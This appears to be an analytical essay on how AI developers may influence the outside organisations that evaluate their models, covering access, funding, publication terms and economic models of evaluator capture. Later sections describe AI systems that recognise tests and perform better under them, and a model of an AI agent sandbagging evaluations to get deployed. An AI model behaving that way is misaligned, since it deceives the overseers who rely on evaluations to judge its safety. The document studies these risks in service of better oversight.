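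METR's published work provides a partial test of its independence. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In November METR published another report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which NPR says caused concern in the field. An evaluator that simply served Anthropic would have published neither. The reports can't show whether METR would have been harsher with different donors.

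### Access and computing credits

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, in an amount it calls significant. It disclosed in one report that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The disclosure is good evidence that METR has a motive to stay on friendly terms with these companies, because METR had no reason to invent one. It doesn't show that the motive has changed any of METR's conclusions.

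An evaluator that turns down a developer's money can look for other donors, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model or a version without safety filters. SecureBio requests unfiltered versions to test what a model could do if someone got around the filters. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

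Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that under OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors, only two seem able to talk to employees and none can read Slack, where staff message each other. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's agreement requires it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had written in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

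OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz considers all four organisations credible and welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Anthropic describes the access it is giving as employee-like.

These limits allow OpenAI to steer its evaluators away from a problem. They also have the innocent purpose of keeping trade secrets from rivals. Nobody has shown that OpenAI has used them to hide anything. Such a case would be hard to detect, because evaluators don't know what they would have heard from employees they never met.

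A developer could also make a model look better by training it on the evaluator's tests. SecureBio forbids this, and keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, SecureBio has reason to suspect the shared ones have leaked. It also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't adjust a model to pass particular tasks.

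### Time

The clearest figures on how much time evaluators get come from SecureBio's disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model, which NPR describes. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four.

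SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so the figure of 20 days reflects what evaluators think they need. But shorter periods are common. SecureBio had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April (SecureBio, 2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

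A shortage of time generally favours the developer, because an evaluator that runs fewer tests is likely to find fewer problems. The figures don't show that OpenAI cut the time for that reason, since a company in a hurry to release a model would leave its evaluators short of time whatever it expected them to find. By disclosing the four days, SecureBio at least lets readers decide how much weight to give its results.

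For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first planned to give researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, two days on site. They eventually had six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have relied on the incomplete records.

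Even with six days, the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI did extend their access, and METR and Redwood praised what it eventually provided.

### Jobs and equity

Much less is public about job offers. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that Anjali Gopal, who co-led SecureBio's AI project, moved to Anthropic. One such move shows that people can go from an evaluator to a developer, but not whether the hope of a job affected anyone's findings. A better test would compare different evaluators' verdicts on the same models, as researchers did with credit ratings, but that would be difficult today because there are so few evaluators and their reports are so short.

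OpenAI's November announcement includes rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This rule would protect trade secrets but also make the evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

Some evaluators are businesses that a developer could buy. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of such a large sale could give an evaluator's owners a strong reason to please the developer, although Goodfire's owners apparently preferred to stay independent. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, so a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

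Personal ties are another possible channel. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. One commenter on Bass's claims treated this as a conflict of interest for METR. The marriage would matter to METR only if Coefficient Giving was involved in METR's funding, which Bass has not proved.

### Publication rights

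In 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with assessors. Under these terms, whatever an assessor learns from an unreleased model is confidential, and the assessor needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The publication clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so the assessor has to trust OpenAI not to withhold approval for other reasons.

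In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. The claim about October comes from anonymous sources and the companies partly dispute it, but Anthropic itself said that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators'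 reports.

Apollo has published more exact terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. SecureBio likewise does not let developers remove unfavourable results, and it states whether redactions affect its conclusions.

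Under terms like these, readers at least learn that something is missing. They may not learn how serious the omission is, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

#### What happened to the Hugging Face report

The best evidence that a developer has influenced an evaluator's published work comes from the evaluators themselves. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from the redacted information, and they stood by their findings.

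The researchers were also concerned more broadly that the report might discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. OpenAI could have this influence without threatening anyone, because it was free to refuse evaluators access next time. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the concern only softened a few adjectives or changed something that matters for safety.

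Companies have also had a say in other METR reports. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public. METR also applies its confidentiality levels to information about its own funding and its relationships with AI companies (METR, 2026). Some confidentiality is unavoidable, but secrecy about relationships makes it harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest.

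An evaluator on friendly terms with a developer can still publish an unfavourable report. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity and looks forward to more work with developers. It also reports that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

### Criticism and pressure

The most serious public dispute over pressure involves a developer's own staff rather than an evaluator. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

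Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement published in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI really fired him for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

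OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it adds that the investigation uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

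The dismissals are established, but the motive is disputed. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished a serious leak or ordinary cooperation with an evaluator. The effect on other employees may be similar either way. Someone who sees colleagues lose their jobs after talking to METR, and doesn't know what they did wrong, has a reason to tell the next evaluator less. Balesni says former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak, but there is no independent evidence of how many feel this way.

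Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI included METR in its November programme, so it has not ended the relationship.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings as minimum conditions for their work.

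### Laws, bills and public money

Evaluators have little bargaining power partly because developers can usually do without them. Kokotajlo argues that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Current rules and proposals mostly require less.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What it does about independence |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Encourages companies to use an independent auditor or evaluator, without saying how |
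| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and the conditions they worked under |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Relies on independent verification organisations |
| California's two laws | Signed in 2026 | Set up a framework for such organisations and a state registry of AI auditors |
| EU AI Act | Law | Recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, but doesn't require it |

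Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The idea of independent verification organisations comes from Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the bill. In Fathom's framework, the government licenses these organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

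Anthropic backed the two California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. OpenAI also supports the verification organisations in the federal bill, and says it would prefer a federal requirement to state ones. The companies' support is only a weak sign that they expect to control the evaluators, as it would be for any industry that backs an expert regulator.

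A licence or registry can exclude evaluators that are incompetent or have an obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient organisation on the list and paying it directly. Gujarat's auditors held official certificates when they were reporting dirty factories as clean. Anyone judging such a law should therefore look first at who assigns the evaluator, who pays it and who receives its findings.

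The European Union also pays some evaluators itself. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor whether AI gives more people access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. METR's contract with the European AI Office covers methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. No developer can withhold the fee for this work. But both organisations rely on developers for early access to models in their other work, so they still have a reason to stay on good terms with those developers.

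## Testing the results on AI evaluation, assumption by assumption

In most of the models, the principal appoints an evaluator, who makes the decision. In 2026 an AI developer usually picks its own evaluator and keeps the release decision, so some results apply only with changes and others don't apply at all. The table lists seven assumptions, the result that depends most on each, and a verdict for when the developer lobbies its evaluator.

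| Assumption | Result that depends on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The principal chooses the evaluator | Choosing a stricter evaluator can offset lobbying | Fails while the developer chooses |
| The evaluator's decision binds | Delegating within limits beats asking for advice | Fails for most releases today |
| The evaluator knows the state | Full delegation beats deciding uninformed up to a bias of 0.289 | Holds with changes: the largest acceptable bias is smaller |
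| The principal knows the bias | The best cap or floor depends on the bias | Holds with changes: set limits for the largest plausible bias |
| The career audience wants accuracy | Career stakes make an evaluator work | Fails where developers are the audience |
| Mistakes come to light | Fear of exposure keeps an evaluator honest | Holds with changes: somebody has to look for the mistakes |
| There is one interested party | Lobbying shifts the decision by a predictable amount | Holds with changes: the amount is no longer predictable |

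### Who chooses the evaluator

A regulator that wants a stricter evaluator to offset lobbying can't appoint one while the developer does the choosing.

The developer wants a lenient evaluator, and little stops it from choosing one. In the running example, the developer avoided the most lenient evaluators because the regulator would have raised the floor. That reason disappears where no regulator sets a floor. The developer still needs people to believe the verdict, though, and a favorable report from an obvious ally would persuade few customers or legislators.

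A regulator that licenses evaluators but lets the developer pick one controls only part of the choice. Suppose it licenses every evaluator with a bias between −0.1 and 0.2. A developer that wants weaker conditions will pick the most lenient, at −0.1, so the regulator should set the lower limit with that evaluator in mind. The same problem would arise under the proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where companies could switch between competing licensed regulators. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) suggests using auditors that the developer does not choose.

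*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements that American states are trying. California lets evaluators apply for official status but doesn't require developers to use one. Connecticut's pilot lets the state select up to five organisations. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

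Choosing the evaluator isn't enough if somebody else controls the resources it needs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects. Where evaluators designed the tests but others controlled the computing power, funding or access to models, the evaluators were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a supplier's approval. The study also covers joint tests by government institutes. Singapore and Britain led one such exercise in 2025 and ran models for it. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the records don't show it running any models.

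### Whether the verdict binds anyone

Dessein's ranking of delegation above advice assumes that the principal has the authority to decide and can delegate it. When the developer has that authority, the regulator has nothing to delegate, and the evaluator is advising the party it is supposed to check.

In the running example, the developer's preferences differ so much from a neutral evaluator's that the developer would learn nothing from advice it could not verify. The evaluator can influence the developer only by providing evidence the developer can check or by telling someone else. Publication rights therefore matter much more here than in the standard model, where the principal hears the advice directly.

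A law that requires an audit makes the verdict binding only if it also sets the consequences of failing. If failing blocks release, the results for yes-or-no decisions apply. If the evaluator sets release conditions within legal limits, the results on caps and floors apply.

### What restricted access does to the case for delegating

An evaluator with incomplete access doesn't know *t*. Let *v* be the average loss that its remaining uncertainty adds. Under full delegation the regulator loses *b*² + *v*, and deciding uninformed still loses 1/12. Full delegation is therefore better only if

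*b*² + *v* < 1/12.

With *v* = 0.05, the largest acceptable bias falls from 0.289 to 0.183. For example, *v* is 0.05 if the evaluator learns *t* exactly in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest.

| How often the evaluator learns *t* | Loss from remaining uncertainty (*v*) | Largest bias at which full delegation beats deciding uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0.289 |
| 75% | 0.021 | 0.250 |
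| 40% | 0.050 | 0.183 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.091 |

A developer can thus weaken the case for delegation by withholding access, without offering or threatening anything. If an evaluator with full access is too cautious by 0.2, the regulator's loss from delegating is 0.040, about half its loss from deciding alone. With *v* = 0.05, the loss from delegating rises to 0.090, and the regulator does better to take the decision back and set 0.5.

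The developer would prefer an uninformed regulator to a fully informed cautious evaluator. The cautious evaluator sets every decision 0.5 above what the developer wants, a loss of 0.25. If the regulator instead sets 0.5 every time, the developer loses 0.173 on average. A fully informed neutral evaluator is better for the developer than either, with a loss of only 0.09. In this example, the developer prefers an uninformed regulator once the evaluator's bias exceeds about 0.12, so it has reason to share information with evaluators it finds reasonable and withhold it from strict ones.

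Delegating within limits still helps when the evaluator has only partial access, but most of the gain is lost. If the regulator decides alone, its loss is 0.083. With full access and *b* = 0.2, the best cap reduces the loss to 0.029. If the evaluator learns *t* only 40% of the time, a cap at about 0.55 reduces it to 0.070.

These figures assume that the regulator infers nothing from a refusal to give access. A developer that knows its system is safe would want the evaluator to see that, so a refusal is some evidence of danger, though a developer may also refuse to protect trade secrets. A regulator could respond by promising the strictest conditions (*y* = 1) whenever a developer gives too little access. The developer would then lose 0.72 on average by refusing, compared with 0.25 under the cautious evaluator. The promise works only if developers believe the regulator would keep it even for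 a popular product.

#### How far evaluators are from knowing the state

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest.

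The state also changes over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore tie each finding to a particular version and use. For the regulator, *v* starts above zero and rises after every update until someone tests again.

#### When a little access is worse than none

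Giving the evaluator better information can hurt the regulator when the decision is yes-or-no. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves this for a principal who must either act on public information or delegate the decision to a biased agent who knows more. Delegating is strictly better than acting on public information only if the agent's information could lead it to either decision and the principal would agree with the agent each time after seeing the same information.

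Suppose 40% of systems are sound. As before, the regulator gets 1 from releasing a sound system, −2 from releasing an unsound one and 0 from refusing, so it wants a system released only if the chance that it is sound is at least 2/3. A lenient evaluator requires only a 1/2 chance.

| How often the evaluator's tests are right | Chance that a system that passes is sound | What the evaluator does with it | Value to the regulator per system |
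|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | Refuses | 0 |
| 70% | 61% | Releases | −0.08 |
| 80% | 73% | Releases | 0.08 |

Tests that are right between 60% and 75% of the time do harm, because they are good enough to persuade the evaluator but too poor to satisfy the regulator. A developer that controls access would choose the bottom of that range. At 60%, the evaluator is only just willing to approve release, and 48% of systems get through. A regulator that knew how poor the tests were would keep the decision for itself. Xu assumes that the regulator knows both this and the evaluator's preferences.

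### When outsiders don't know the bias

AI evaluators have published few verdicts, and critics disagree even about whom a given evaluator favours. Setting limits based on the largest plausible bias still works, as long as someone has the power to set them.

Disclosure narrows the range of plausible biases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds divestment rules and a cap on the share of staff from the industry. A list of shareholdings shows which decision an evaluator has a financial motive to favor, but not how much that motive affects the decision.

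### Who judges the evaluator

In Holmström's model, career stakes motivate the agent to work because employers want ability and can see results. An AI evaluator has several audiences, and the developer that supplies its access can end its work soonest. Adan and colleagues draw on research by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure are under pressure even if nobody censors them.

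Foundations or governments that fund an evaluator are another audience for its work. They may well want accuracy, but they may also prefer alarming or reassuring findings. The favourable result about career stakes is therefore most plausible for an evaluator with both independent funding and access that no developer can withdraw, and few evaluators have both today.

### When mistakes stay hidden

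Incidents will reveal some mistakes, but not a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. Repeat audits solved a similar problem in Gujarat. An AI system is also harder to test because it may recognise the test and behave better than it does in ordinary use.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes sampling that ordinary use. Before the period starts, the auditor picks at random which cases it will examine and locks the list cryptographically. It can't change the list afterwards, and the system can't tell which cases count.

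For example, suppose a system fails 10% of its ordinary tasks. It recognises 80% of conventional tests and fails those a quarter as often, or 2.5% of the time. The conventional tests then show a failure rate of 4%, while the sealed sample shows 10% on average.

A regulator can use the same sample to score the evaluator. deVadoss applies a squared-error penalty, which is smallest on average for an evaluator that reports the true rate. If the evaluator reports 4% instead of 10%, its expected penalty per case rises only from 0.0900 to 0.0936. The regulator would have to attach a lot of money to that small difference to outweigh a tempting offer from the developer.

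The method needs a system already in use, so it can't inform the first release. deVadoss also does not solve the case where the company controls who judges whether each task failed. All tests of the method use synthetic data, and nobody in the model lobbies the auditor.

Counting only failures can bias an evaluator. deVadoss shows that a regulator that counts only the system's failures will always prefer to replace a deteriorating system with a more reliable fallback, such as human staff, however expensive the fallback is. An evaluator judged on such a count has reason to be too strict, like the adviser whose failed recommendations are the only mistakes outsiders see.

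### How to pay evaluators that developers can see coming

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government should reward private regulators, which act as the evaluators here. Each evaluator decides whether to invest in good tests, and investing lowers its profit by 1. In the paper's main example, good tests catch an unsafe company 60% of the time and poor ones never do. Companies see how good their evaluator is before deciding whether to neglect safety.

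The government might pay a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. Where good tests are enough to deter companies, an evaluator that invests has no unsafe companies to catch and gets a payoff of −1, while one that doesn't invest gets 0. So evaluators don't invest, and companies stay unsafe.

Alternatively, the government can pay 1.2 to every evaluator except those it finds to have missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this a vigilant incentive. An evaluator that invests now keeps 0.2, and one that doesn't gets nothing. When Bova and colleagues simulated 50 evaluators and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers, the bounty had almost no effect, but the vigilant incentive led many but not all evaluators to invest.

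This qualifies the older advice to reward an evaluator for every problem it proves. That reward works if the problem exists regardless of who evaluates. But if a developer behaves well only when it expects a good evaluator, the evaluator earns nothing for the problems it deters. Reputation can have the same flaw if people trust only evaluators that find faults. Gujarat's accuracy pay avoided this by rewarding correct readings from clean and dirty factories alike.

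The vigilant payment depends on the government discovering what evaluators missed. If it discovers only a share *m* of the misses, an evaluator with poor tests keeps the payment the rest of the time. The payment then has to exceed 1/*m*, which is 2 if the government discovers half of the misses and 10 if it discovers a tenth.

A company could also easily outbid this incentive. Bova and colleagues discuss capture but don't model it. In their example, an evaluator gains only 0.2 by investing, so any larger payment from a company could undo the incentive. Bringing a new AI capability to market is worth 100 per period on the same scale. Raising the government's payment would help, but they find that a very high payment leads evaluators to slow companies down even where society would prefer that the companies take the risk. They suggest that a company would struggle to capture many evaluators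 with overlapping duties, but this is less reassuring if the company can choose which evaluators to use.

### More than one interested party

Rival developers, investors, customers and campaign groups all have a stake in an evaluation, and they can help the principal. Groll and O'Halloran review a 1995 model by David Epstein and O'Halloran in which interest groups tell Congress what an agency is doing, which improves Congress's control over the agency. They also describe Isidoro Mazza and Frans van Winden's finding that lobbying at several levels of government can sometimes reduce capture. But groups with opposite aims offset each other only if they have similar influence, and a developer can offer an evaluator early access to a model, which no campaign group can do.

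The AI system being tested may also respond to how its results will be used. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an AI agent that knows its own capability and chooses how well to perform in an evaluation. Performing below its ability lowers its immediate payoff, but the agent also values being deployed. If nobody uses the score afterwards, it performs as well as it can. The more often the score affects later decisions, the stronger its incentive to underperform, or "sandbag". The delegation models recommend making an evaluator's verdict count, but doing so could therefore worsen the evidence behind it. None of the older models allows for this, because what their regulators measure, such as a factory's smoke, doesn't respond to how the reading will be used.

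### A simulation of a captured evaluator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, customers, funders, a regulator and the media. In one experiment, the evaluator becomes a company that depends on developers' fees. Developers can then pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score. Those that pay also learn more about how new benchmarks weight different skills.

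The set-up has real-world precedents. Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, before releasing Llama 4. Dave and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

The experiment had two modes, one in which fixed rules governed every participant and another in which language models made the strategic choices for developers, funders and the regulator. The main outcome was market concentration, measured by the sum of squared market shares, which is 0.17 for six equal firms and 1 for a monopoly.

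| Mode | Runs | Change in concentration when the evaluator depends on fees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 30 | +0.041 (*p* ≈ 0.20) |
| Language models | 2 | −0.029 |

The two modes show effects in opposite directions, and Dave and colleagues say that neither is established. In both language-model runs, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction grew slightly, by 0.010 on average. We would expect this if developers publish only their best result, but two runs can't show how large the effect is. The researchers also set the early-access advantage high enough to stand out from random variation, and removed the usual reporting delay to show the mechanism at its most extreme.

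So the simulation doesn't resolve any questions about capture. It also leaves out much of what the older theory covers, including the evaluator's reputation, competition between evaluators, and rules on conflicts of interest. In the simulation, capture means that developers can buy extra attempts and information, not that the evaluator softens a verdict.

### The model that nobody has built

No published model appears to join delegation, career stakes and lobbying for AI evaluators. The nearest ones each leave out at least one part.

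| Work | Choice of how much to delegate | Evaluator's career | Lobbying of the evaluator | About AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groll and O'Halloran | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Li | No | Yes | Yes, with information | No |
| Bova and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| deVadoss | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dave and colleagues | No | No | In part, through fees | Yes |

Other formal work on AI regulation uses different players. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) has a regulator and model providers, with no evaluator between them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has users, developers and regulators, and gives the regulators their own incentives.

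A crude combination is possible in the running example. Let the evaluator's reputation gain κ for each unit of strictness, and let *s* be the weight of the developer's interest. The evaluator then sets

*y* = *t* + (*b* + κ/2 − *sg*)/(1 + *s*).

With a neutral evaluator, κ = 0.2, *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.3, the decision is too lenient by only 0.033, because the evaluator's caution about its career offsets most of the lobbying. The regulator loses 0.001 as a result. If restricted access adds 0.05 to that loss, it adds about 45 times as much as career stakes and lobbying together. A regulator in this position should bargain for access before worrying about the evaluator's motives.

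The formula's main weakness is that it treats each influence as fixed. In practice, a job offer changes what helps the evaluator's career, and a developer may decide how much access to give after seeing how strict the evaluator is. A proper model would have to determine these choices together.

### Whether the older results carry over

The best argument for using the older results is that they don't depend on the technology. They apply when the evaluator knows more than the principal, interests differ, and the interested party can exert influence. All three conditions hold in AI evaluation. Similar problems have appeared in credit ratings and pollution audits, which have little in common except those incentives. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) notes that economists have already done much of the work on monitoring, testing and principal–agent problems,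 and that applying it properly to AI would be useful.

A failed assumption can be useful too, because the theory often predicts what happens when it fails. For example, if developers choose their evaluators, lenient evaluators should win more business. Legislators can also make many of the failed assumptions hold by changing the rules, as the Gujarat experiment did.

The strongest objection to applying these results to AI is that AI differs in ways that affect the evidence. A second measurement can expose a false pollution report, but nobody can check a system's chance of causing a rare disaster by measuring it again. The system may also change its behaviour in response to the test. In addition, the results on reputation and kept promises rely on a long series of similar decisions, whereas there are very few AI developers and their releases differ greatly in importance. *AI Testing Should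 Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* warns that any particular theoretical model may omit something important and mislead practitioners who take it at face value.

These objections cast more doubt on the numbers than on the direction of the effects. The running example's bias of 0.1 is no basis for setting a real cap, but it would take an unusual argument to show that an evaluator becomes more independent when the developer chooses it, pays it and limits what it sees. Starting in 2028, Illinois could collect better evidence by assigning auditors to some developers at random, letting the other developers choose their own, and having a separate team repeat part of each audit.
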